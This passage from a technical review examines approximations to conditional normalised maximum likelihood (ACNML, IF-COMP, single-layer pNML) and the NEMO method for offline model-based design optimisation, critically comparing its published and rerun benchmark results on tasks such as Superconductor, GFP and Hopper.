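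A comparison with naive CNML raises doubts about why ACNML did well. On digits, ACNML's normaliser was higher than naive CNML's for almost every ordinary test image and for most rotated ones. The Gaussian restrained the refits less than the real training data did, so ACNML was more cautious than the method it approximates. It was better calibrated than naive CNML on the rotated digits, but the extra caution hurt it on the ordinary ones.

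Part of ACNML's advantage on unfamiliar images may therefore come from approximation error that happened to be useful. Naive CNML was also better calibrated than the single network on rotated digits, so the refits seem to help. But naive CNML isn't exact either, because five more epochs of training may not reach the best-fitting model. Zhou and Levine found it too slow to run on the photographs.

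### IF-COMP: one gradient per label

Ng, Grosse and Ghassemi (2024), in *Measuring Stochastic Data Complexity with Boltzmann Influence Functions*, estimate the refitted probabilities without changing the parameters. Their method, IF-COMP, needs the gradient g(y) of the log loss for each candidate label y, and a matrix G that measures how strongly the training data constrain each direction in parameter space. (G is the average Fisher information.) The self-influence of a label is

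IF(y) = g(y)′ G⁻¹ g(y).

It is large when the label would push the parameters hard in a direction that the data barely constrain. A refit with that label changes its probability from p(y) to approximately p(y)(1 + IF(y)/n). After normalisation, the prediction is

q(y | x) = p(y) [1 + (α/n) IF(y)] / [1 + (α/n) Σ p(y′) IF(y′)],

where α is the number of ordinary rows that the imagined measurement counts as. With α = 0 the formula returns the original prediction. The designer can change α afterwards without recomputing the gradients.

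The formula multiplies a label's original probability, so a probability of one in a million stays negligible unless the label's self-influence is enormous. Overconfident networks assign such low probabilities to many labels. Ng and colleagues therefore multiply the network's raw outputs by a factor β before applying the formula, and a β below 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. The "Boltzmann" in the title refers to this adjustment. The adjustment mattered a great deal in an experiment on finding mislabelled training images. Without it (β = 1), the regret followed the network's own error and added no useful signal.

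In linear regression with α = β = 1, IF-COMP gets the normaliser and the regret right but the shape of the distribution wrong. The average self-influence divided by n is exactly the leverage h, so the normaliser is 1 + h and the regret is log(1 + h). But the distribution's standard deviation is σ√((1 + 3h)/(1 + h)), which never exceeds 1.73σ, however large h is.

| Leverage h | Exact CNML | One influence step, then normalise | IF-COMP |
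|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2σ | 1.25σ | 1.15σ |
| 3 | 4σ | 0.5σ | 1.58σ |
| 8 | 9σ | 0.14σ | 1.67σ |

All three are close to the data at low leverage, but using a 10th percentile from IF-COMP's distribution would lower the predicted score by almost the same amount at h = 8 as at h = 3. In this setting a designer would do better to subtract a multiple of the regret. Increasing α doesn't raise the ceiling of 1.73σ.

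After a one-off calculation of G, IF-COMP took 0.016 seconds to predict a CIFAR10 image with ResNet-18, compared with 0.23 seconds for a version of ACNML that used the same approximation to the curvature. On a small network for digits, IF-COMP was about seven times faster than ACNML.

To check the estimates, Ng and colleagues retrained a CIFAR10 network on each of 60 test images with every possible label, 600 refits in all. The correlation between IF-COMP's regret and the regret from retraining was 0.93 for CIFAR10 images and about the same for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The correlations for IF-COMP and all the other methods dropped considerably on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the training photographs. The retraining penalised any change in the original predictions and parameters, so the check compares IF-COMP with a restricted refit, not with exact CNML.

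On corrupted CIFAR10 images, IF-COMP had a lower calibration error than ACNML, Bayesian averaging and an ensemble of separately trained networks at the three highest of five severity levels. The ensemble was better at the second-lowest level, and all methods were similar at the lowest. IF-COMP also did better than the base network with the same β but no refits, so making the probabilities less extreme can't account for the whole gain. This partly answers the doubt about ACNML.

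The usual measure of how well a method detects unfamiliar inputs is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing gives 50%. Ng and colleagues compared IF-COMP's regret with 20 other scores on networks trained on digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, testing each network on unfamiliar images that were either similar to the familiar ones or very different. IF-COMP's regret came first in four of the six comparisons. For CIFAR-10, it reached 92.2% on similar images, against 90.6% for the next-best score, and 95.6% on very different ones, against 93.5%. For CIFAR-100, it reached about 79% on both and ranked in the middle.

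These results are consistent with the weak correlation on distant images. Detection only requires unfamiliar inputs to score higher than familiar ones. An optimiser must also decide which of two unfamiliar designs is safer, and this requires the size of the regret to be accurate.

### Reading the regret from the last layer

Bibas, Feder and Hassner (2021) also avoid gradients in *Single Layer Predictive Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They treat everything before the output layer as a fixed way of turning an input into a list of features, and derive a formula for refitting only the output layer.

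Let h be the leverage of the new input, computed from these features, and let s = h/(1 + h). A refit moves the raw output for the proposed class by a fraction s of the distance to a target value, just as it moves the fitted value in linear regression. If the network originally gives class i a probability of pᵢ, the refitted probability is

pᵢ / (pᵢ + pᵢˢ(1 − pᵢ)),

and the regret is the logarithm of the sum of these over all classes. At s = 0 the refits change nothing and the regret is zero. As s approaches 1, the refitted probability approaches 1/(2 − pᵢ), so even at infinite leverage an unlikely class rises only to about a half. This approximation therefore can't give the uniform prediction that exact CNML can reach.

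The method adds very little computation to an ordinary prediction and needs no retraining or tuning. Bibas and colleagues found that unfamiliar images tended to produce shorter feature vectors than familiar ones. Shorter vectors have lower leverage, so the raw formula would have treated these images as more familiar. To correct for this, the researchers scaled all feature vectors to a length of 1.

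They then tested the regret on 74 combinations of network, training set and unfamiliar images. With a DenseNet classifier trained on CIFAR-100, using the regret instead of the network's highest class probability raised the AUROC for photographs of house numbers from 82.6% to 96.2%. With a ResNet-34 classifier, the AUROC rose from 79.3% to 90.9%. Adding the regret to stronger detection methods helped in nearly every combination, though many of these already scored above 95%, leaving little room to improve.

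*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025), an independent comparison of 22 detection scores, reports more mixed results for single-layer pNML. On vision transformers, a newer type of image network, it was among the best scores for images very different from the training classes. On convolutional networks, which Bibas and colleagues used, the best scores were mostly simpler ones based on the network's raw outputs or the geometry of its features. The best score depended on how training had arranged the features, so a score's success on one network is weak evidence that it will work well on another.

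The most serious weakness for an optimiser is that the regret vanishes when the network is very confident. Bibas and colleagues point out that if the network gives one class a probability of 1, the regret is zero however unusual the input. In their formula, confidence can cancel out the effect of leverage well before the probability reaches 1. The table uses a surrogate that classifies proteins as dim, medium or bright.

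| Protein | Leverage | Dim, medium, bright | Normaliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, moderately confident prediction | 0.2 | 0.02, 0.08, 0.90 | 1.06 |
| Strange, moderately confident prediction | 3 | 0.02, 0.08, 0.90 | 1.55 |
| Strange, extremely confident prediction | 3 | 0.000001, 0.000001, 0.999998 | 1.06 |

The third protein is as strange as the second, but its normaliser is about the same as the familiar protein's. A search that tries to raise the probability of "bright" moves towards predictions like the third one. The leverage usually rises too, which pushes the normaliser up, but scaling the feature vectors to a fixed length limits how far the leverage can rise. Penalising the leverage itself would be safer in a design search, because it doesn't depend on the network's confidence.

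### Continuous scores and language models

Like normalised maximum likelihood, full conformal prediction refits a model with every candidate label, but it uses the refits to build an interval instead of a probability distribution. The interval contains the labels whose errors look typical compared with the errors on the training data. Most surrogates predict a continuous score, and *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* (2025) handles this case without retraining by treating the network as linear in its parameters near the trained solution. Each error is then a linear function of the candidate label, so the method needs neither a grid of labels nor a refit for each one.

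Under the same approximation, a network behaves like a linear regression whose features are the gradients of its output with respect to its parameters, so CNML would have a closed form. Its prediction would be a normal distribution with a standard deviation of (1 + h)σ, where h is the leverage in those gradient features. This keeps the dependence on leverage that IF-COMP's distribution loses, but the network still has to be nearly linear over the distance that the refits move its parameters. For design, Fu and Levine instead trained one network per candidate score in parallel with the search.

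Recent work on NML has been more theoretical than practical. Vituri and Feder restate the exact per-label formula as the minimax solution for predicting one outcome from a fixed training set, but they don't offer a way to reduce the computation it requires. *Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Modern Machine-Learning* (2025) gives a regret bound for next-word prediction that depends mainly on the complexity of the true model and only slightly on the size of the model class. This is encouraging for very large networks, but the analysis doesn't involve refitting a model for each possible next word.

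No published method appears to apply such refits, exact or approximate, to a language model. One obstacle is the number of labels. IF-COMP's time per input rose from 0.016 seconds with the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 to 0.19 seconds with the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. At that rate, even a small network like ResNet-18 would need about a minute and a half to predict one token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of 50,000. This obstacle doesn't apply to every use, since a question with two possible answers would need only two gradients.

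The curvature matrix is the other obstacle. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) explains that multiplying a gradient by the inverse of this matrix is difficult for complex networks, and that the inverse may not exist if training hasn't converged. IF-COMP ensures that an inverse exists by using the Fisher information and adding a small constant to its eigenvalues, but it still has to approximate a very large matrix.

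### Costs and known biases

The costs below are for one new input, after any one-off preparation.

| Method | What it refits | Cost | Training data needed at prediction time | Known bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive CNML | Whole network | Several epochs per label | All of it | Can become uniform if the network fits every label; results vary during retraining |
| Deep pNML | Last layers | Ten epochs per label | All of it | Overconfident on adversarial images |
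| ACNML | Whole network, with a Gaussian in place of the data | Five or ten gradient steps per label | None | Underconfident on many familiar inputs; more cautious than naive CNML on digits |
| IF-COMP | Nothing; it estimates the effect of a refit | One gradient per label | None | Distribution too narrow at high leverage in linear regression; regret less accurate on very different images |
| Single-layer pNML | Output layer, by formula | Little more than an ordinary prediction | None | Regret close to zero when the network is extremely confident |

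## Running the optimisation with NEMO and spotting failure

These approximations treat each input as a separate problem. But a search visits a long chain of inputs, each close to the one before, so the refitted networks from one step are a good starting point for the next. Fu and Levine use this in NEMO (normalised maximum likelihood estimation for model-based optimisation), which has one network for each candidate score and keeps training all of them as the search changes the inputs.

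### The loop

The implemented version works as follows.

1. Cut the range between the lowest and highest measured scores into K equal bins (20 or 40 in the experiments), and round every score down to the bottom of its bin.
2. Create K networks, one for each bin, and train them all on the dataset in the ordinary way.
3. Make a slow-moving copy of each network, called a target network.
4. Start 128 designs from the best-scoring rows of the dataset.
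5. For each network, draw one of the 128 designs at random, add it to the training data with that network's bin as its label, and take one gradient step.
6. Move each target network 5% of the way towards the network it copies.
7. For each design, average the scores from the K target networks and move the design one step uphill on that average.
8. Repeat steps 5 to 7.

The network for the top bin therefore always trains on the designs as if they were excellent, and the network for the bottom bin as if they were very poor. The target networks come from reinforcement learning, where they make training more stable.

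Running this loop for 50 rounds with 40 bins takes 2,000 gradient steps on the networks, plus the initial training and the gradients used to update the designs. Exact CNML would need 256,000 complete refits for the same search.

### The discretised logistic output

A network that sorts scores into bins usually has one output per bin. Rounding the scores can leave such a network with flat regions, where a small change in the design hardly changes the prediction and the gradient is close to zero. NEMO's networks instead compute a single number μ(x), the internal score, and compare it with K evenly spaced thresholds:

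oₖ = σ(μ(x) − k/K), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Output oₖ is the predicted probability that the design's score reaches bin k, so the outputs have to fall as k rises, although the paper prints a plus sign. A measured score in bin 12 of 20 becomes twelve ones followed by eight zeros, and the network learns to answer 20 yes-or-no questions. Fu and Levine called this a thermometer encoding in an earlier workshop paper. The average of the outputs is the predicted score on a scale from 0 to 1.

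The designs are updated by gradient ascent on μ rather than on the predicted score. The predicted score rises at a rate of about 0.24 per unit of μ at μ = 0.5, but only 0.004 at μ = 6, where nearly all the outputs are already close to 1. Using the gradient of μ avoids this loss of slope. For a single network the substitution is harmless, because the predicted score always rises with μ and so the two gradients never point in opposite directions.

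Fu and Levine's proof of this doesn't extend to an average over K networks. Suppose one network has μ = 6, and moving a design to the right lowers its internal score by 1 per unit of distance. Another has μ = 0.5, and the same move raises its internal score by 0.5 per unit. Moving the design to the right then lowers the average internal score but raises the average predicted score.

Fu and Levine compared the logistic output with a standard categorical one, which gives each bin its own probability. On the superconductor task, the best designs from both were good, but the categorical version had a much worse median. On a task of designing active molecules, the categorical version came closer but still did worse.

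The logistic output is less suited to measuring uncertainty. The thresholds span only one unit of μ, while each output needs 4.4 units to rise from 0.1 to 0.9. With K = 20, no middle bin can get a probability above 1.25%, even if many training designs score in that bin. Dividing μ − k/K by a small constant such as 0.05 would allow sharper predictions. Training also maximises the likelihood of the K yes-or-no answers rather than the probability of the correct bin, so even a fully trained network doesn't exactly match the refitted model in the CNML formula.

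### Where practice departs from CNML

In Fu and Levine's outline of the algorithm, each step forms the CNML distribution and adjusts the designs to increase its mean. The implementation instead increases the unweighted average of the internal scores and never computes the normaliser. The implementation is best understood as an ensemble whose members are trained to disagree about the current designs.

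The networks also lag behind the designs. Each network draws one of the 128 designs per step, so it trains on any particular design only once every 128 steps on average. The designs are updated with Adam, a form of gradient ascent that rescales each coordinate's step, at a learning rate of 0.1. A design that keeps moving in the same direction moves about 0.1 per step in each coordinate, which adds up to almost 13 units before the same network trains on it again. The target networks add another delay, because they take 14 steps to absorb half of any change.

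Drawing designs at random also weakens the imagined measurement. Over many steps, the 128 designs share the weight that CNML would give to one, so a design far from all the others counts as only 1/128 of a measurement, which in linear regression divides its leverage by 128. On a brightness scale from 0 to 100, a protein with a prediction of 90 and a leverage of 3 would then have an equal average of 89, compared with 60 after full refits. Designs that move as a group reinforce one another and come closer to the full effect.

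Another departure would remain even if every network were fully refitted at every step, because NEMO holds the networks fixed when it computes the design's gradient. The gradient therefore leaves out how the refits would change if the design moved. In the earlier example of a line with slope b, the equal average of the refits peaks at a leverage of h = 1. But the refits made at any one point average to a straight line with slope b/(1 + h), which is always positive, even beyond that peak.

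| Leverage at the design | Slope of the equal average | Slope that NEMO follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.556b | 0.833b |
| 1 | 0 | 0.500b |
| 3 | −0.125b | 0.250b |
| 8 | −0.086b | 0.111b |

An optimiser that followed the equal average itself would turn back once the leverage passed 1, but NEMO's designs would keep going. They would hardly slow down, because Adam's rescaling largely cancels the effect of the shrinking slope.

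The refits still change the direction of the search. In the earlier example, the two features had variances of 100 and 0.01. If both have a weight of 1 and there are 100 training rows, the fixed-network gradient at the point (1, 1) is almost 1 along the first feature and almost 0 along the second, where there is little data. So in the linear case, NEMO steers designs away from poorly covered directions but gives the search no stopping point.

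Neural networks may behave better than this. Kim and colleagues list NEMO among the methods whose developers report that results hold up as the number of steps grows, and Fu and Levine got worse results when they switched off the network updates. But Fu and Levine don't include the number of steps in their list of settings, and the linear calculation suggests that a designer should limit it.

### The sine demonstration

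Fu and Levine use a one-dimensional example to illustrate the benefit of training networks to disagree. They took a small training set from the function sin(x), sorted the values into 32 bins and compared CNML with a bootstrap ensemble of 32 networks. Each network in a bootstrap ensemble trains on its own random resample of the data and starts from its own random weights. Both methods used the same kind of network, so the main contrast was in what made the 32 networks differ.

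CNML was confident and fairly accurate where there were training points, and spread its probability widely over the bins away from them. The ensemble's networks tended to give similar predictions even far from the data, so the ensemble was confident there and sometimes wrong. Resampling and random starting weights don't require the networks to differ at any particular input, whereas CNML trains each of its networks on a different label for the input being evaluated.

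The demonstration fairly illustrates the principle but provides little evidence about NEMO as a search method. It used categorical outputs, had no moving designs and covered one smooth function of one variable.

### Choosing the settings

| Setting | Fu and Levine's choice | Reason to raise it | Reason to lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of bins K | 20 or 40 | Less rounding error | Cost grows in proportion to K |
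| Middle of the label range | Midpoint of the measured scores | Less pessimism about promising new designs | Unfamiliar designs score lower |
| Weight of the added design | Typically 1/N, for N training rows | Networks separate faster | Networks may stop fitting the real data |
| Learning rate of the networks | 0.005 or 0.05 | Networks keep up with the designs | Training can become unstable |
| Learning rate of the designs | 0.001 to 0.1 | Faster search | Networks have more time to adapt |
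| Network steps per design step | 1 in the published listing | Closer to a full refit | Cost, and instability at high learning rates |

A brightness scale from 0 to 100 divides into 20 bins of 5 points or 40 bins of 2.5 points. Rounding down lowers the average candidate label from 50 to 47.5 with 20 bins and to 48.75 with 40. In linear regression the equal average depends only on this average label, so extra bins add little to NEMO's score. They matter more to a designer who wants a percentile of the full distribution. Fu and Levine used fewer bins and smaller networks on four of their six tasks to save computation, and didn't tune either choice.

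The weight of the added design is easy to get wrong. When the rest of the objective is the average loss over a training batch, a weight of 1/N makes the design count as one ordinary row. If the code instead appends the design as a row to a batch of 128 drawn from the 21,263 superconductors, the design counts as about 166 ordinary rows.

A different problem arises if the design appears only in occasional, random batches. *MURAL* tested this on a query whose proposed label differed from those of nearby points. The loss jumped whenever a batch contained the query, and the refit took longer to settle. Adding a reduced-weight copy of the query to every batch, as the method usually does, removed the jumps.

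Fu and Levine also varied the number of network steps taken for each step of the designs. With a low network learning rate of 0.0005, more steps helped on both the superconductor and the molecule task, probably because one small step barely separates the networks at a weight of 1/N. With a rate of 0.05, fewer steps worked better on superconductors, and it was unclear whether extra steps helped on molecules. Fu and Levine conclude that many steps at a low rate are a consistently good choice. However, they used a rate of 0.05 for their main superconductor results, even though extra steps made performance worse on that task at that rate.

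### Signs of failure

A plot of each network's predicted score for a given design against the label that network trains on covers most of the checks. In linear regression with full refits, the points lie on a line with slope h/(1 + h). A flat line means the networks predict the same score despite their different labels, and a slope of 1 means each network reproduces its own label.

| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
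|---|---|---|
| The networks agree on the current design but differ at its earlier positions | The networks lag behind | Slow the designs down or take more network steps |
| The normaliser stays near 1 far from the data, even after full refits | The model class is too rigid | Try a more flexible class and distrust the prediction |
| Predictions are nearly uniform on held-out rows close to the training data | The networks are too flexible, or the added designs have too much weight | Penalise large weights or reduce the designs' weight |
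| The average score approaches the label midpoint as the designs move away | The label range determines the score | Lower the midpoint or stop the search earlier |

To tell lag from rigidity, the designer can take a few current designs and retrain only the top and bottom networks to convergence, with the design in every batch. This takes two refits per design instead of K. If the two networks' predictions move apart, the running networks were lagging. If they still agree, the data determine the prediction within that model class, which is reassuring only if the class is right. For example, the straight line fitted to 1,000 measurements of a curved function would pass every test of agreement even though its prediction is 52 points too high.

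NEMO doesn't compute the normaliser, so the designer has to calculate it by adding up the probability each network assigns to its own bin. This requires narrower sigmoids than those in the printed formula, or a categorical output.

The opposite failure occurs when the networks can fit any label. Zhou and Levine warn that this can make predictions uniform, even on inputs where a designer would hope for a useful prediction. Testing each network separately on held-out data is worthwhile, because the networks for the top and bottom bins train on the most extreme labels and are likely to degrade first.

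To check for drift towards the midpoint, the designer can lower every candidate label by 10 points and retrain the networks at the same designs. In linear regression with full refits, the average score then falls by 10h/(1 + h), where h is the leverage. That is 1.7 points at a leverage of 0.2 and 7.5 points at a leverage of 3. If a design's score falls by most of the 10 points, the data have little influence on that score.

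Kim and colleagues describe a further check that doesn't depend on the surrogate's predictions, in which Damani and colleagues train a classifier to tell the dataset's designs from the optimiser's. The classifier's output roughly measures how far the designs have moved, and the designer can use it to limit the number of steps.

### Tuning without the true objective

The designer can't try several settings and keep the best, because finding the best would require new measurements, which an offline search doesn't allow. In *Design-Bench*, Trabucco and colleagues forbid queries to the true function "even for hyperparameter tuning".

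The obvious substitutes are unreliable. Ranking the settings by the surrogate's score for the final designs would favour settings whose designs most exploit the surrogate's errors, which is the optimiser's curse again. As with ACNML, the log loss on held-out rows can't be used to decide how cautious the networks should be far from the data.

Fu and Levine chose both learning rates and the update rate of the target networks by a grid search "to achieve the highest performance", but didn't say how they measured it. They judged their ablations by true scores, and if the grid search used true scores too, the published settings depend on information that a laboratory wouldn't have. Copying those settings to a new problem is also risky, because the learning rate for the designs varied a hundredfold across the six tasks.

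*Offline Model-Based Optimization via Policy-Guided Gradient Search* states that no earlier method provides any procedure for choosing such settings. This is too strong, since *Design-Bench* recommends an offline procedure for each method it tests. For plain gradient ascent, it puts the designs and scores on a common scale and sets the step length from the number of dimensions d. Kim and colleagues give the recommended learning rates as 0.05√d for continuous designs (about 0.46 for a superconductor with 86 components) and 2√d for discrete ones. Trabucco and colleagues still found gradient ascent sensitive to the rescaling and to the number of steps, and they leave the general problem of choosing settings to future work.

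Kim and colleagues also mention a proposal to set aside part of the dataset for validation. The high-scoring rows are the most informative ones to set aside because they resemble what the search is meant to find, but doing so removes them from the surrogate's training data.

A designer can tune some of NEMO's settings without measuring true scores, by comparing the running networks with fully retrained ones at a sample of visited designs. If the two give nearly the same predictions, the network learning rate, the number of network steps and how fast the designs move are adequate. This test doesn't determine the label range, the weight of the imagined measurement or the number of search steps, which together decide how far from the data the search may go. The designer has to choose those in advance, from knowledge of the problem.

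## Does NML beat standard likelihood training in input optimisation?

In most published comparisons, NEMO's best design beats the best one from plain gradient ascent, but its typical design is often no better than gradient ascent's typical design. The size of the advantage also varies widely between papers. The comparisons report only the quality of the final designs, not the surrogate's predictions for them, so they can't show directly that NEMO reduces model exploitation.

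### The six tasks

Fu and Levine tested NEMO on six tasks from an early version of Design-Bench.

| Task | Aim | What the optimiser can change | Source of the "true" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductor | High critical temperature | 81 properties of the material, such as atomic radius | Regression model |
| GFP | Bright fluorescent protein | 238 amino acids | Regression model |
| MoleculeActivity | High activity in a drug test | 1,024 yes-or-no features of the molecule's structure | Regression model |
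| Hopper | Controller for a hopping robot | 5,126 neural-network weights | Simulator |
| Ant | Body of a four-legged robot | 60 sizes, positions and angles | Simulator |
| D'Kitty | Body of another four-legged robot | 56 sizes, positions and angles | Simulator |

The regression models are separate from the surrogates and stand in for laboratory measurements. Below, "evaluator" means whatever supplies the true score.

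Each method proposed 128 designs per run, with 16 runs per task. The most important baseline here is "Forward", which is plain gradient ascent on a single network's prediction. Another baseline, "Ensemble", does the same on the average prediction of a bootstrap ensemble like the one in the sine demonstration.

### The original results

The first table gives the true score of the best design in the batch (the 100th percentile), averaged over the 16 runs. The ± figures are standard deviations across runs.

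| Task | Best in training data | NEMO | Forward | Ensemble | NEMO's lead over Forward, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductor (kelvin) | 73.9 | 127.0 ± 7.3 | 89.6 ± 9.2 | 88.0 ± 10.4 | 12.7 |
| GFP | 3.152 | 3.359 ± 0.036 | 2.894 ± 0.001 | 2.924 ± 0.039 | 52 |
| MoleculeActivity | 6.558 | 6.682 ± 0.209 | 6.636 ± 0.066 | 6.525 ± 0.116 | 0.8 |
| Hopper | 1,362 | 2,130 ± 507 | 1,051 ± 285 | 1,877 ± 704 | 7.4 |
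| Ant | 108.5 | 393.7 ± 6.1 | 399.9 ± 4.9 | not reported | −3.1 |
| D'Kitty | 215.9 | 431.6 ± 47.8 | 390.7 ± 49.2 | not reported | 2.4 |

The second gives the median design (the 50th percentile).

| Task | NEMO | Forward | Ensemble | NEMO's lead over Forward, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductor (kelvin) | 66.4 ± 4.6 | 54.1 ± 5.1 | 48.7 ± 2.6 | 7.2 |
| GFP | 3.219 ± 0.039 | 2.894 ± 0.000 | 2.910 ± 0.020 | 33 |
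| MoleculeActivity | 5.814 ± 0.092 | 6.401 ± 0.186 | 6.412 ± 0.123 | −11.3 |
| Hopper | 390 ± 43 | 185 ± 73 | 363 ± 80 | 9.7 |
| Ant | 326.9 ± 5.2 | 318.0 ± 12.1 | not reported | 2.7 |
| D'Kitty | 180.8 ± 34.9 | 255.3 ± 6.4 | not reported | −8.4 |

The last column of each table is calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations. A lead of more than about two standard errors is unlikely to come from the random seeds alone. But all 16 runs use the same data and evaluator, so this column doesn't account for errors in either.

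Judged by the best design, NEMO clearly wins on Superconductor, GFP and Hopper, ties on MoleculeActivity, and loses on Ant by a small but probably real 1.5%. Its 10% lead on D'Kitty is less certain. That lead is 2.4 standard errors, and at least one of the twelve comparisons in the two tables would reach that size by chance about a quarter of the time.

The medians are more mixed, with NEMO leading on four tasks and losing on two by margins far too large to be noise. On D'Kitty, the median design from plain gradient ascent was better than the best training design, while NEMO's was worse. Fu and Levine describe the results as very large improvements on two tasks and competitive performance on the other four, which is fair for the best designs but too generous for the medians.

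The figure of 52 standard errors makes the gain on GFP look larger than it is, which is about 16%. Forward scored 2.894 at both percentiles with almost no variation, and so did a Gaussian process, a common Bayesian surrogate that Fu and Levine also tested. Two such different methods are unlikely to get the same score by chance, so the evaluator probably gives 2.894 to a wide range of proteins, including those that both searches found.

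### One network against forty

NEMO trained 40 networks on Superconductor and MoleculeActivity and 20 on the other tasks, while Forward trained one. Averaging several networks tends to cancel their individual errors, so part of NEMO's advantage might come from averaging rather than from NML.

On Superconductor and GFP, the ensemble of networks trained by ordinary likelihood did about as well as a single network, so the number of networks can't explain NEMO's lead there. On Hopper, the ensemble achieved about three quarters of NEMO's gain for the best design and more than four fifths for the median, and the remaining differences are only about 1.2 standard errors. Averaging networks may therefore explain most of the improvement on Hopper.

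### The ablation without NML

Forward also took its settings from the benchmark, whereas Fu and Levine tuned NEMO's learning rates themselves. They therefore ran an ablation that removes these differences. It uses the NEMO algorithm unchanged, except that the networks' learning rate is zero once the search begins, so the networks stay as they were after their initial training. The search updates the designs by gradient ascent on the average of these fixed networks' predictions.

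The ablation covers Superconductor, MoleculeActivity and GFP, with results shown only as curves. On Superconductor, most designs improved little when the networks stayed fixed, which is clearest in the median. The other two tasks showed the same trend. This is the closest published test to a direct comparison of NML with likelihood training, and it favours NML.

But setting the learning rate to zero stops two kinds of training. During a normal NEMO search, each network trains on its own imagined label for the current designs and keeps training on the real data. If the initial training was too short, the extra training on the real data could account for some of the improvement. A control that continued training on the real data without the imagined labels would have shown whether it did.

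The ablation also started from the worst designs in the dataset, to make improvement easier to see, while the main experiments started from the best. A search that starts from the worst designs can improve for a long time among designs that resemble the training data, where an ordinary surrogate is fairly reliable, but one that starts from the best has to move away from the training data much sooner to improve.

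On MoleculeActivity, NML training beat fixed networks in the ablation, but in the main experiment Forward had the better median by 0.59, more than three times the larger of the two standard deviations. The starting point, or some other difference in the set-up, therefore matters. A benefit measured from the worst designs may not carry over to the search a designer would run.

### True scores without predictions

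Fu and Levine don't report the surrogate's predictions for the final designs, although these are available at the end of any search and easy to record.

Without them, we can't tell why NEMO's designs scored higher. NEMO may have avoided inputs that the surrogate overestimated. It may also have taken shorter steps and stayed closer to good training designs, or moved in a better direction while still badly overestimating the result. Step length is a serious possibility because Fu and Levine tuned the learning rate for updating designs for NEMO alone.

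The Hopper medians suggest, indirectly, that NEMO reduced exploitation but left a good deal of it. NEMO's search started from the dataset's best controllers, the top one scoring 1,362, but half of its final controllers scored below about 390. The search moves each design towards a higher average internal score, so many designs probably got worse as that score rose. Some of the starting controllers may already have scored poorly, so the size of the fall is unknown. Forward's median was lower still, at 185.

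### Which later papers reran NEMO

*RoMA* (Yu, Ahn and colleagues, 2021) compares its own method with NEMO and plain gradient ascent on the same six tasks. Yu and colleagues reused earlier results unless they stated otherwise, so the scores for NEMO and gradient ascent are the ones Fu and Levine published, and the table does not replicate those results.

On a scale where 1 is the best design in the training data, the best design in the batch averaged 1.687 across the tasks for NEMO and 1.237 for plain gradient ascent. The median design averaged 0.960 for NEMO and 0.862 for gradient ascent, so NEMO's median design was on average slightly worse than the best training design.

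Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Bidirectional Learning for Offline Infinite-width Model-based Optimization*, reran NEMO alongside plain gradient ascent, running each method eight times on each of seven tasks. Five of the tasks are GFP and the later versions of Superconductor, Ant, D'Kitty and Hopper. The other two are TF Bind 8, where the aim is to find an eight-letter DNA sequence that binds strongly to a particular protein, and UTR, where the aim is to find a 50-letter sequence that makes a gene more active.

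The table gives the rescaled score of the best design in each batch, where 1 is the best score in the full dataset. The methods were given only part of that dataset. The third column comes from the 2022 Design-Bench paper, in which Trabucco and colleagues ran plain gradient ascent themselves. They cited NEMO but didn't benchmark it.

| Task | Best in training data | Plain gradient ascent, Design-Bench paper | Plain gradient ascent, rerun | NEMO, rerun |
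|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.483 | 0.488 |
| Ant | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.764 | 0.814 |
| D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.888 | 0.924 |
| Hopper | 1.000 | 1.035 | 0.989 | 1.959 |
| TF Bind 8 | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.491 | 0.905 |
| GFP | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.150 |
| UTR | 0.593 | 0.695 | 0.666 | 0.694 |

In the rerun, NEMO beat plain gradient ascent on six of the seven tasks. The strongest confirmation of the original paper came on Hopper, where NEMO again scored about twice as high as plain gradient ascent, even though Chen, Zhang and colleagues used much larger networks, with six layers instead of two.

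NEMO's advantage over plain gradient ascent on the Superconductor task almost disappeared in the rerun. NEMO scored about 90 kelvin and gradient ascent about 89, compared with 127 and 90 originally. The rerun figures are converted from rescaled scores, using a range of about 185 kelvin implied by the raw and rescaled scores in the Design-Bench paper. Both the inputs and the networks had changed since the original experiment, and either change could be responsible.

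### The collapse on GFP

On GFP, NEMO went from a clear win to a mean score of 0.150, with a reported spread of ± 0.270. Eight runs would produce exactly these figures if one scored 0.864 and the other seven about 0.048, which is close to the score of the dimmest protein in the dataset. So in seven of the eight runs, even the best of NEMO's 128 proteins probably did not fluoresce noticeably. Plain gradient ascent, by contrast, reached 0.864 with almost no variation.

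A cautious predictor should prevent this kind of failure. The cause is unclear, because the paper doesn't give the surrogate's predictions for the failed proteins. NEMO's networks may have become unstable, or the search may have found proteins whose scores they all overestimated. RoMA's rerun score of 0.558 ± 0.395 fits a similar pattern of five successes and three failures, so the problem wasn't specific to NML.

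The paper calls its ± figures standard errors in one place and standard deviations in another. By the same arithmetic, the GFP figures fit only if they are standard deviations. On that reading, NEMO's lead over plain gradient ascent is 2.2 standard errors on Ant, 2.8 on D'Kitty, 4.0 on UTR, 6.9 on Hopper and 18 on TF Bind 8. The two methods are indistinguishable on Superconductor.

### Median designs in the reruns

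Comparing median designs, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found NEMO ahead on Ant, D'Kitty and Hopper, level on TF Bind 8, and behind on Superconductor, GFP and UTR. They also ranked 11 methods on every task. When ranked by best design, NEMO averaged 5.4 and plain gradient ascent averaged 7.9. When ranked by median design, both averaged 5.4.

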